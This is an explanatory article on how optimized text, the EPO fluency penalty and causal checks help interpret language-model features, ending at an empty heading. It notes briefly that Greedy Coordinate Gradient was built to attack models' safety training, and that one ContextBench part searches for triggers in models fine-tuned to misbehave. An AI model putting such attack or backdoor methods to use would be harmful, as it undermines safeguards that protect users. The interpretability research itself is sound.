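# Fluency constraints and causal checks for text optimized to activate a language model's features

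## How optimized text can activate a feature without explaining it

Optimized text is a sequence of tokens that a search program assembles to maximize one chosen quantity inside a language model. Researchers use it to find out what that quantity represents. The text is often gibberish, and even when it reads well, it may show little about what the quantity does on ordinary input. Researchers therefore use two kinds of control. One restricts the search to token sequences that are probable as language. The other tests whether the text affects the model's output through the same internal parts as ordinary text.

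### Features and their top examples

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At every position in the text, each of the model's layers outputs a long list of numbers, and the model turns the final layer's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A *feature* is a quantity inside the model that researchers think represents something about the input, such as that the passage is in Korean. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, which is one number in a list. More generally, a feature can be a *direction*, a vector in the space of a layer's possible lists. The feature's *activation* is then how far the layer's current list extends along that vector.

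Single neurons often make poor features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few entries may be active at a time. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* splits a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such entries. Each entry is called an *SAE latent* and has its own direction. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the word "latent" because it is still an open question whether these entries match the features that the model itself uses.

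Researchers usually learn what a feature responds to by running the model over a large corpus and reading the passages that activate the feature most, called its *top dataset examples*. These passages can mislead even though no program optimized them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google. The neuron's top sentences were about the meaning of songs in Quora questions, opened with a date in Wikipedia passages, and described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase in novels. Across four corpora, the annotated neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Randomly chosen directions in the model's activation space looked as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82 percent of the top-sentence sets for random directions,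 compared with 80 percent for neurons and 14 percent for sets of randomly drawn sentences. Top dataset examples therefore show what a feature responds to within one corpus, which may be a small part of the range of text the model can read.

A search needs no corpus. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out in *ADAPT* that any corpus that is practical to scan is smaller than the model's training data. They add that if two properties always occur together in the corpus, such as a topic and the language of the text, its passages cannot show which one the feature tracks. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) note in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that a search takes much less compute than a corpus scan for a single feature, although one scan serves thousands of features at once.

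### One step of the search

A program can't adjust text in small steps along the gradient, as it can with an image's pixels, because each position in a text must hold a whole token. Many searches get around this with a step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for attacking models' safety training.

1. Write each token of the current text as a row of zeros with a single one at that token's place in the vocabulary. Multiplying this row by the model's embedding table gives the same vector as looking the token up, but a multiplication has a gradient and a lookup has none. One backward pass then yields, for every position and every vocabulary entry, an estimate of how the activation would change if that entry stood there.
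2. At each position, keep a shortlist of the entries with the best estimates. Thompson and colleagues keep 512.
3. Make candidate texts by choosing a position at random and putting in an entry from its shortlist. Thompson and colleagues make 32 candidates from each text they are working on.
4. Run the model on every candidate, read off the activation, and keep the best.

Then the program starts again from the text it kept. Thompson and colleagues run 300 rounds on twelve-token texts, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

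The fourth step matters because the gradient is a poor guide, and only running the candidates shows which ones raise the activation. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but swapping a token is a much larger one. Cardoso and colleagues checked the gradient's estimates on latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the shortlisted replacements that raised the activation, good and bad gradient ranks were almost equally common, although a disproportionate share of the large gains came from the top ranks.

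These four steps score a text only by how strongly it activates the feature. A program that follows them will accept any text that scores higher, regardless of whether it makes sense or how it produces the activation.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Researchers use a language model to measure how probable a text is as language. For each token, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. The average over the text is its *cross-entropy*, measured in nats, and a lower value means more predictable text. *Perplexity* is the exponential of cross-entropy. If every token had a probability of 1 in 40, the perplexity would be 40 and the cross-entropy would be the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7 nats.

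That is a typical value for short passages. Thompson and colleagues give a mean of 3.7 nats for twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large public training corpus, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9 nats, a perplexity of about 365. Each further 1.1 nats multiplies the perplexity by three. A perplexity in the low hundreds is less alarming for a twelve-token passage than for a long document, because the model has little context to predict from.

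### What a high activation leaves open

Suppose a search returns a text on which a feature's activation is twice as high as on any passage in the corpus. Three questions are still open:

- Would text like this ever occur?
- Does it show what the feature responds to on natural text, meaning text of the kind the model met in training or meets in use?
- Does its effect on the output use the same *pathway* as natural text, that is, the same later units and connections?

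Cross-entropy helps indicate whether optimized text would occur in practice, and text optimized without a fluency limit often would not. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied prompts that a program had optimized to produce particular outputs. They found that these prompts consisted mostly of punctuation and noun tokens that are rarer in the training data. They could also distinguish the prompts from natural ones using small subsets of the model's activations.

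An optimized text can be plausible and still unrepresentative of the natural text that activates the feature. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts with the highest activation under their own method need not resemble those on which the feature usually fires. Many features respond to several unrelated things, and a search for the maximum will tend to return whichever one activates the feature most strongly.

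The pathway question is about what happens after the feature fires. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) therefore measures separately which input tokens switch a feature on and which output tokens it makes more likely. Activations alone cannot show that the model uses a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that showing this requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

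Two standard interventions test how a feature affects the output. *Ablation* removes the feature's contribution while the model runs, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. If the output changes, it depended on that contribution in that run. *Activation patching* replaces part of the internal state in one run with the corresponding part from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. Both tests can succeed for the wrong reason, but unlike a list of high activations, they measure effects.

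*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a case in which the ranking of latents did not match their causal effects. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked its SAE latents by a statistic based on how their activations vary with the answer across natural prompts. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, though this edit was only a quarter as large. They picked this case after the fact as an illustration, but their broader results also show a mismatch. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they used a linear fit to natural prompts to predict the effects of removing single latents. Where removal had any effect, the prediction matched its sign in only 17 to 35 percent of cases.

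### A toy model with two numbers

A made-up example separates the three questions. Suppose a model's internal state is two numbers, x and y, and the feature's activation is 0.6x + 0.8y. In natural text, x ranges from 0 to 4 and y is always 0. The top dataset example therefore has x = 4 and an activation of 2.4. Someone who looked only at natural text would conclude that the feature represents x.

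A search program does not have this restriction. A unit of y adds 0.8 to the activation and a unit of x only 0.6, so if some odd token sequence increases y, the search will tend to use it. If the search ends at (1, 5), the activation is 4.6, nearly double the highest value on natural text, and 4.0 of that comes from y. This result is almost entirely wrong as an account of what the feature responds to on natural text.

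The text's effect on the output depends on the rest of the network. The table gives two versions, one in which the output depends only on x and one in which it is x + max(0, y − 3).

| Text | State | Activation | Output if it reads only x | Output if it is x + max(0, y − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| Top dataset example | (4, 0) | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
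| Optimized | (1, 5) | 4.6 | 1 | 3 |

If the output depends only on x, the record activation has very little effect, and the model behaves as it would on an unremarkable natural text with an activation of 0.6. In the other version, the output is 3, of which 1 comes from x and 2 from a term that is zero on all natural text. This version is more misleading because an output of 3 is not unusual, since natural text with x = 3 also produces it. A researcher who saw the activation and the output rise together might well conclude that the feature pushes the output up and that the optimized text shows how.

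The extra term is a *hidden pathway*. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the name for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states but becomes active, and influences behavior, under an intervention. They are concerned with direct edits to the state, but a strange enough text could put the model in such a state without any editing. They consider a departure from natural states harmless to many claims when later computation ignores it, as in the version that reads only x, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway. They add that the harm depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know what the network could be made to do, for example, has good reason to care about y.

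Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a similar toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is the third unit plus twice the second. The second unit is zero on every input, but setting it to any other value would change the output. They call such a direction dormant, and they call a direction causally disconnected if changing the value along it never affects the output. By these definitions, y is causally disconnected in the version of the toy above that reads only x, and dormant in the version with the extra term.

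No amount of natural text could distinguish the two versions, because both outputs equal x whenever y is 0, as does x − 7y. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that natural prompts reveal how the output depends on the state only along the directions in which those prompts vary, and that the data are compatible with every possible slope along any other direction. Guo and colleagues propose computing gradients inside the network, but here gradients would not reveal the pathway, because max(0, y − 3) is flat until y passes 3 and its gradient at every natural state is zero. To detect the pathway, one has to either push y past 3 or hold later units to their natural range and see what disappears. Liu and Chen (2026) take the second approach in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using pathways they planted in real models.

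A fluency limit constrains the tokens without checking the state, so it helps only if the text that reaches y is improbable. Suppose the search must stay below 5.9 nats. If the only sequences that bring y to 5 are jumbles at around 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100, the limit excludes them and the search returns to texts that vary x. But if a passable sentence at 4.5 nats, a perplexity of 90, also brings y to 5, the limit allows it, with its activation of 4.6 and its hidden pathway.

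A reasonably fluent sentence may still not appear in the corpus. At a perplexity of 40, there are about 40^12, or roughly 10^19, typical texts of twelve tokens. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile to find the top examples for one neuron, but no feasible scan could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

A limit can also reject informative text. A garbled sequence that puts the state at (6, 0) has an activation of 3.6, higher than any natural passage, and it affects the output only through x, as natural text does. At 9 nats, it is rejected along with the garbled sequences that reach y.

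## A penalty for improbable text: experiments on neurons and SAE latents

A search can stay close to plausible text by subtracting a penalty for improbable tokens from each candidate's score. Researchers first used such penalties on prompts meant to produce a particular output. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) added a weighted fluency term to its search. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that a fluency term reduced the number of strange tokens but made the prompts match the original prompt less closely. In January 2024, Thompson and colleagues applied the idea to features inside a model, with an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO).

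### What EPO maximizes

EPO gives a text t the score

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the feature's activation and C(t) is the text's mean cross-entropy in nats per token. The weight λ is an exchange rate. If λ is 2, a text that is one nat less predictable has to activate the feature by more than 2 extra units to score higher. If λ is 0, only activation counts, and with a single text in play the program is plain Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

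C can come from a different model than the one that contains the feature, but the two models must share a tokenizer because both gradients must apply to the same vocabulary entries. Thompson and colleagues report that larger models gave text that was easier to understand. In their experiments, Pythia-12B, an open model trained on the Pile, both supplied C and contained the feature. The penalty might help the search itself or only make the results easier to read.

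No single λ suits every feature, because activations come on different scales and some features lose much more activation than others when the text has to be fluent. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons. For neuron 2 in layer 12, the best text with a perplexity below 100 had an activation of 4.95, compared with 6.78 for the best text at any perplexity. For neuron 1 in layer 7, the figures were 0.22 and 3.41. An arbitrary cutoff can strongly affect this comparison, since a text with a perplexity of 112 gave the layer 7 neuron an activation of 1.98.

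EPO therefore uses eight values of λ at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, and leaves the choice to whoever reads the output. It returns a Pareto frontier, the texts for which the search found no alternative with both higher activation and lower cross-entropy.

### Selection and restarts

The program starts from eight random texts, one for each λ. In every round it makes 32 variants of each text with the step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, but uses the gradient of the whole score, including the penalty. It runs the model on all 256 candidates and, for each λ, keeps whichever scores highest. A variant of one λ's text can therefore replace the text for another λ, and the same text can be kept for several. When Thompson and colleagues forbade such duplicates, the results were substantially worse. Because candidates are shared, a token that strongly activates the feature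 can spread from the text for a low λ to those for higher λs, once a variant containing it is fluent enough to score highest there. Later rounds can then build more fluent text around it.

The search still gets stuck because it changes one token at a time. When an important word consists of two tokens, swapping only one ruins the word and makes the text less fluent, even if swapping both would be an improvement. So the program restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best under it, and discards the rest of the population. This shrinks the frontier to a single point, but ten rounds later the solutions are typically substantially better along the whole frontier. Later variants of EPO in *ContextBench* (2025) use other language models to rewrite the texts or fill in the words around the most active tokens.

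### Seven texts that predict "dog"

In their first test, Thompson and colleagues maximized an output instead of an internal feature. They took the logit of "dog", which is the model's raw score for it as the next token, and subtracted the highest logit of any other token. A positive difference means that "dog" is the model's top prediction. The program rejected any text that contained "dog", because without this rule it often repeated the word. Two runs gave the frontier below. The last column divides each gain in logit difference by the extra nats it required.

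| Text | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) | Logit difference | Gain per extra nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 10.9 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 94 | 4.54 | 1.13 | 5.1 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 2.7 |
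| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 341 | 5.83 | 3.59 | 0.7 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | 0.05 |

The last column also shows which of these texts scores highest for a given λ. It is the last text reached by moving down the table while the gain per nat is larger than λ. This is the second text at λ = 10, the fourth at λ = 1, and the sixth at λ = 0.1.

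Plausible texts achieve most of the gain in logit difference. Thompson and colleagues consider a twelve-token text to be within the training distribution if its cross-entropy is below 6 nats; the mean in the Pile is 3.7. The first five texts meet this criterion. Between the first and the fourth, the logit difference rises by 4.82, which multiplies the odds of "dog" against its strongest rival by about 120. Between the fifth and the last, perplexity increases 55-fold, while the odds increase slightly less than threefold.

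The subject also changes with λ. The most fluent texts are about animals (*animaux* is French for "animals") that startle or annoy someone. The others begin with "canine" and look like fragments of a caption or a web page. Fixing λ at 10 would have produced only the first kind, and fixing it at 1 only the second.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10 most closely. It responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." They ran EPO 60 times from different random starts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest among texts below 5 nats varied from 0 to 8.6. The neuron was the same every time, so this spread comes from the search, and a single run can fall far short of the highest activation EPO can find.

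Nearly all the texts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase to do with examples. An ordinary instruction about programming a frequency, ending in "so for example", had an activation of 7.34, and its 3.48 nats made it more predictable than the average Pile passage. The Spanish word "ejemplo" reached 7.64 in a jumble at 9.66 nats. Misspellings worked as well. A text with "Exsample" reached 5.04 at 3.89 nats, and one with "For exampl," reached 8.06 at 6.85 nats. Other texts combined several cues, such as "(ie example, if", which reached 6.71 at 3.81 nats, and "example f.ie.", which reached 7.43 at 8.02 nats. Thompson and colleagues think the last is probably an adversarial attack on circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e."

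The misspellings best show why the method is useful. People make such errors, so the neuron's response to them is part of its natural behavior, but a researcher would have to search a great deal of text to find them. The piled-up cues are useful because they suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, although hardly anyone would write "example f.ie." At around 4 nats, the optimized texts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than anything in the 500 million tokens of the Pile used for comparison.

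Activations below 5 are much harder to interpret, because many prompts with no connection to examples also produce them. Thompson and colleagues concede that their analysis neglects these prompts. A search for the maximum will tend to miss them too, but a run that stalls, say at 2.4, may return text that has nothing to do with examples. A researcher who ran EPO only once could then mislabel the feature.

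High activations did not always make a neuron easier to interpret, either. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO beat the top dataset example, which had an activation of 4.6 at 4.3 nats. But EPO's texts contained words like "nodal" and "subsystem", list items like "1:", and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not easily work out what the neuron does.

The penalty also leads the program to pad the text with words that do not help activate the feature. If the activation does not depend on the token at some position, only the penalty affects the choice there, so the program picks a predictable token. To distinguish padding from the words that activate the feature, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacement tokens at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. In their text for a layer-2 neuron, only tokens near the end mattered. For neurons in layers 12 and 17, earlier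 tokens mattered too.

### Fluent text for directions picked at random

EPO needs only a gradient from its target, so it can also run on a direction that nobody thinks is meaningful. Thompson and colleagues tried this in Pythia's *residual stream*, the running list of 5,120 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers and looked for text that moved the state as far as possible along each one. They compared EPO with 1,024 strings of random tokens and with a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. They measured results in standard deviations among the random strings.

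With no fluency limit, EPO reached the highest activations. When EPO was limited to texts below 6 nats, the best Pile passages did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. This comparison favors the corpus a little, because the limit did not apply to Pile passages. It still qualifies the paper's more general statement that optimized text consistently activates features more than dataset examples do, since EPO's advantage for these directions came from improbable text.

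So EPO can find reasonably fluent text for a random vector. Finding such text shows only that some plausible text pushes the model's state far in the vector's direction. This seems to be true of most directions, so it isn't evidence that the model uses the vector.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation for why the text often looks meaningful as well. In BERT, sentences with similar content lie close together in activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from the same neighborhood and resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. When annotators found a pattern in a set of ten sentences, it covered an average of 6.9 sentences if the set was the top ten for a random direction, 6.8 if it was the top ten for a neuron, and 5.1 if the sentences were chosen at random. A second reason probably applies to Pythia. A random vector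 overlaps slightly with many directions that the model uses, and a search can make progress through any of them.

The same doubt applies to SAE latents, even though SAE training is supposed to find meaningful directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A sensible control would be to run EPO on random directions as well as the candidate feature and check whether the candidate's texts are more consistent across runs. Even a clear difference would not show whether later layers use the direction, which can only be tested with an intervention.

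### EPO on SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues recommended trying EPO on SAE latents but did not do so themselves. Another group tried it between May and October 2024 on latents from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and the chat version of Google's Gemma 1 2B. Most of the optimized texts were roughly what one would expect from the top dataset examples. For a GPT-2 latent that responds to talk of legalization, the first attempt gave a mostly readable text with a higher activation than any dataset example. Those examples were easy to exceed, though, because the dataset had only about 3 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Thompson and colleagues scanned for the "example" neuron.

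The researchers had labeled one Gemma latent "something is prohibited", but the optimized texts were mostly about meetings, so the researchers concluded that the label seemed to be wrong. They may be right, but meetings could also be one strong trigger among several. The optimized texts alone are not enough to determine which explanation fits the latent's behavior on ordinary input.

The Gemma runs used twenty-token texts, 750 rounds and values of λ from 1 to 20. They maximized the state's projection onto the latent's direction without applying the SAE's bias and scaling, so these projections are not comparable with the activations in public databases of latents. The runs went wrong in several ways that a stronger penalty might not fix.

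Right after the marker that begins every text, Gemma gave most of its probability to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu", and these fragments dominated the first position. The researchers suspected their change to EPO, which made it propose tokens to which the model gave high probability. But the fragments still dominated when they turned this change off, because the penalty itself favored them. Starting every text with the usual chat prefix helped, because the first free token then came at a point where the model's predictions were sensible. In unfamiliar conditions, text that no one would write can still have low cross-entropy, because the model may give it high probability.

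Repetition was another problem. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", some of the texts with the highest activation were little more than "quite" repeated. The penalty does little to prevent this, because after a word has appeared several times in a row, the model assigns a high probability to it appearing again. The researchers instead displayed texts with lower activation and lower perplexity.

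A third case involved a latent for repeated tokens. One of its top texts contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", which was not repeated. The researchers suspect that the program selected it because the latent's direction raises the score of "shenan" as an output. They had seen something similar with "unwarran" in the texts for a latent that responds to "Hmm". If they are right, optimized text can reflect both what activates a latent and what the latent makes the model more likely to write next.

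They also tried to maximize two GPT-2 latents on the same token: the legalization latent and one for Wonder Woman. A search that maximized the sum of the two activations could raise just one of them, so they used a combination that rewards balance. In its simplest form, it raises each activation to the power 0.1, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power 10. Two activations of 1 then score 1,024, while a 2 and a 0 score 2. Even so, they could not get EPO to work with a reasonable penalty. With a very low one, it found text on which both latents were strongly active, though below their individual maxima. For comparison, the researchers spent a few minutes trying to write such a text by hand. Their attempt ended with "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed", but the latents were active on different tokens, one on "weed" and the other on "Wonder-".

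The padding problem seen in Pythia recurred for some Gemma latents, which depended only on the last few tokens. Raising λ made the openings of their optimized texts more fluent, but those openings did little to help interpret the latents.

### Why the best-scoring text is not a typical one

A fluency penalty disfavors improbable text, but it does not make the selected text representative of probable text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, considers a similar case, a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, and nearly every real sequence has around ten tails. The all-heads sequence is unusual because it is too predictable. Its cross-entropy, the measure used for text, is 0.11 nats per toss, while that of typical sequences is close to the coin's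 entropy of 0.33.

Text generated by language models follows a similar pattern. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of more than 3,000 English stories and summaries for *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. The human-written texts and the texts that people ranked highest had a total negative log-probability near the model's entropy. The texts ranked lowest tended to have much lower values, meaning the model gave them higher probability. In machine translation, the most probable output is often the empty string.

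EPO's penalty has no lower threshold, so it rewards a fall from 3.7 nats to 2 as much as a fall from 5.4 to 3.7, although the first makes the text less typical. This hardly mattered in the Pythia experiments, because most of the texts on the frontiers were above 3.7 nats. It matters more for a latent like the one for "quite", where the predictable text is also the one that activates the feature.

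Some algebra shows what kind of peak EPO is looking for. A text of n tokens has probability p(t) = exp(−nC(t)). Multiplying EPO's score by n/λ, which does not change the winner, turns it into ln p(t) + nf(t)/λ. The winner is therefore the single most probable text under the distribution

q(t) ∝ p(t) · exp(f(t)/T), with T = λ/n.

This is the model's distribution over texts, tilted toward high activation. With twelve tokens, one extra unit of activation makes up for a 160,000-fold drop in probability at λ = 1, and for about a 3.3-fold drop at λ = 10, the top of EPO's range.

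Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use distributions of this form. They note that q maximizes the average score minus T times its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p, which measures how far q is from p. This divergence equals the average negative log-probability of q's texts under p, minus the entropy of q. EPO's penalty corresponds to the first term. The entropy term rewards spreading probability over many texts, which is unnecessary when searching for one best text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make the same distinction for fine-tuning. A model trained only to maximize a reward ends up putting all its probability on the best sequence, while the full KL penalty preserves variety.

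A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a twelve-token stock phrase averages 2 nats per token, giving it a probability of e^−24, or about 4 in 100 billion. Suppose also that one in a million ordinary passages of this length, averaging around 3.7 nats per token, activates the feature equally strongly. EPO ranks the stock phrase higher at every λ above zero, because it has the same activation and a lower cross-entropy. A program that drew texts in proportion to q would return one of those ordinary passages about 26,000 times as often as the stock phrase, because their combined probability is that much higher.

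The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm can draw samples from q. It repeatedly proposes a change to the current text and compares the probabilities of the two versions under q, correcting for how easily each could have been proposed from the other. If the new version is more probable after this correction, the algorithm always accepts it; otherwise, it accepts it only some of the time. In the long run, it visits texts in proportion to their probability under q. Wu and Hilton built such a sampler from the gradient step in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, using the logit of a chosen output token as the score. Because they know how q reweights each text relative to p, they can correct for the reweighting and estimate how often the model produces that token on inputs drawn from p, for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Applied to a feature, the same calculation would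 estimate how often natural text activates it above a given level, which a frontier of best texts cannot provide. So far the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, on inputs whose tokens were drawn independently and so did not form natural language.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, tested sampling on real questions, but they targeted an answer instead of an internal feature. For 371 question-and-answer pairs, they sampled prompts in proportion to the prompt's probability times the probability of the answer given the prompt. They also ran a greedy search to maximize the same product. The sampled prompts came closest to real questions in fluency but gave the answer slightly less probability than the real questions did. The prompts from the greedy search matched the real questions on the answer's probability but were noticeably less fluent. Different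 starting points may explain part of this gap. The sampler began with a question from a model trained to write questions backward from answers, and the greedy search began with random tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that a better start greatly improves both kinds of method.

For a feature like the "example" neuron, a sampler at a very high T would return ordinary text on which the neuron is mostly inactive. At a very low T, it would return text near the same extremes that EPO finds. In between, it would return both phrases about examples and the unrelated prompts with activations up to 5. How often each kind appeared would depend on how common it is and how strongly it activates the neuron.

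## Fluent text that still exploits a shortcut: the ContextBench tests

A fluency penalty makes optimized text more like ordinary language, but the text can still get its score through a shortcut. *ContextBench*, a 2025 benchmark revised in March 2026, includes tasks where a person can check for this, either because the right answer is known or because a reader can see when the text has sidestepped the task.

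In the benchmark's first part, the search has to activate a given SAE latent. The developers chose 205 latents by hand, 102 from Gemma 2 2B and the rest from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They wanted latents that differ in three ways:

- *Density* is the share of tokens on which the latent is active. For the Gemma latents, low means under 0.1 percent and high means over 0.5 percent.
- *Vocabulary diversity* ranges from latents that respond to one word, such as "off", to those that respond to many related ones, such as a cue for German.
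- *Locality* ranges from latents that are active on a single token to those that are active across a whole paragraph.

The three levels of each property give 27 combinations, each with at least four latents, so a method that only works on single-word latents can't do well overall.

The second part has 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, for 500 tasks. The search may rewrite only one sentence of a story. In one story, Max tries a steep new trail and reaches the summit, and the model predicts whether he was "triumphant" or "injured". The search must make "injured" more likely, and its score is the difference between the two words' logits. EPO's solution was "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", the kind of sentence the developers intended.

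The third part uses five models fine-tuned to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. The search is given the behavior and has to find the trigger.

### Why the benchmark also rejects very predictable text

The developers compare methods by the best score each reaches on text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats. The lower bound excludes very predictable text, which is often one word repeated, like the "quite" texts from the earlier Gemma runs. They chose both bounds by experiment, as a rough match for human writing.

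The upper bound is looser than the 6 nats that Thompson and colleagues used. One of their jumbled "dog" texts, which began `canine not running="{{`, would fall inside the ContextBench band. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model used as a baseline, wrote 612 texts for the Gemma latents, and only 261 were inside the band. Since GPT-4o writes fluently, many of the others were presumably too predictable to meet the lower bound.

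To test cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, the developers asked five people to rate 80 sentences from the story task, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The raters agreed closely. The rank correlation between their average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical orderings. This correlation is higher than one might expect, because most automatic fluency measures that need no reference text agree poorly with human judgment.

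The result supports using cross-entropy to rank texts from these methods by readability. But because the methods differ greatly in fluency, pooling their texts can produce a high correlation even if cross-entropy is worse at ranking texts from a single method. A rank correlation also can't show that 3 and 9 are the right cutoffs. The raters judged only whether a sentence read naturally, so their ratings don't show whether it reached the target by a shortcut.

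### Two ways to repair the text during a search

The *ContextBench* team added two methods that interrupt EPO at intervals and let another model improve the text.

In *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o receives the current texts and their scores every 50 rounds and writes new texts. It is instructed to write grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, as well as texts that try out different guesses about what activates the latent. The program crops or pads the new texts to the original length, puts them into EPO's population, and resumes the search. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so it has to base its guesses on what EPO has found.

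*EPO-Inpainting* uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Most language models only predict what comes next. Every 15 rounds, the program freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activation and each remaining token with a probability of 25 percent, then LLaDA refills the rest. In the benchmark's 36-token texts, this keeps about 16 tokens and replaces about 20 at once, which helps with the phrases that EPO cannot improve one token at a time. The method needs an activation for every token, so the developers left it out of their comparison on the stories, where the only score comes from the next word.

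Neither addition takes much time. On one graphics processor, a round of EPO took about a second, a call to LLaDA about half a second, and a call to GPT-4o about seven seconds.

Both methods can make a text more readable without changing what activates the latent. If a latent responds to one odd token, LLaDA will write a plausible sentence around that token, and a reader may mistake the sentence's topic for the latent's meaning. The padding in the earlier experiments posed the same problem, but a plausible sentence is more persuasive.

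### How often each method won

The published comparison covers the 102 Gemma latents. Each cell in the table gives the share of latents on which the row's method found a text with higher peak activation than the column's method did, counting only texts inside the band. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the search without a fluency penalty.

| | Plain EPO | GCG | GPT-4o | Top dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
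| Plain EPO | | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

All three versions of EPO clearly beat the other methods, but it is less certain that EPO-Inpainting and EPO-Assist improve on plain EPO. The 95 percent interval for EPO-Inpainting against plain EPO runs from 50.5 to 69.6 percent, which barely excludes a tie at 50 percent. The interval for EPO-Assist includes a tie.

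The comparisons with GPT-4o and GCG are also more limited than they look. GPT-4o had a text inside the band for only 75 latents and GCG for 80, and the percentages appear to leave out latents for which one of the two methods had no such text. GPT-4o also worked from the top dataset examples and a published description, without the round-by-round feedback that a search gets, and a current model might do better.

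The developers also report average activations, scaled so that the highest top dataset example for each latent should score 1. Inside the band, plain EPO averaged 3.11 and EPO-Inpainting 3.79. These averages may be unreliable, because one top dataset example scored 35.38 on the same scale, when none should exceed 1. The scaling must be wrong for at least that latent, and a few such errors can shift an average a lot. The win rates are more reliable because they compare methods on one latent at a time.

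The results also depend on whether the target is peak or average activation. When the developers optimized and scored the average over the whole text, EPO-Inpainting beat the top dataset examples on only half of the latents, and GCG beat all three versions of EPO. EPO's large advantage is therefore in producing a very high activation on some token, which is little evidence that it can produce the long passages in which a latent for French, for example, is normally active.

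The ranking was different for the stories, where GPT-4o beat plain EPO on 87.5 percent and EPO-Assist on 83.3 percent. GPT-4o had an advantage because its prompt contained the target word, while the copy of GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist had to guess it. Still, asking a language model may work better than a gradient search when a researcher can state the goal in words, which isn't possible for an SAE latent whose meaning is unknown.

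### Latents with misleading labels

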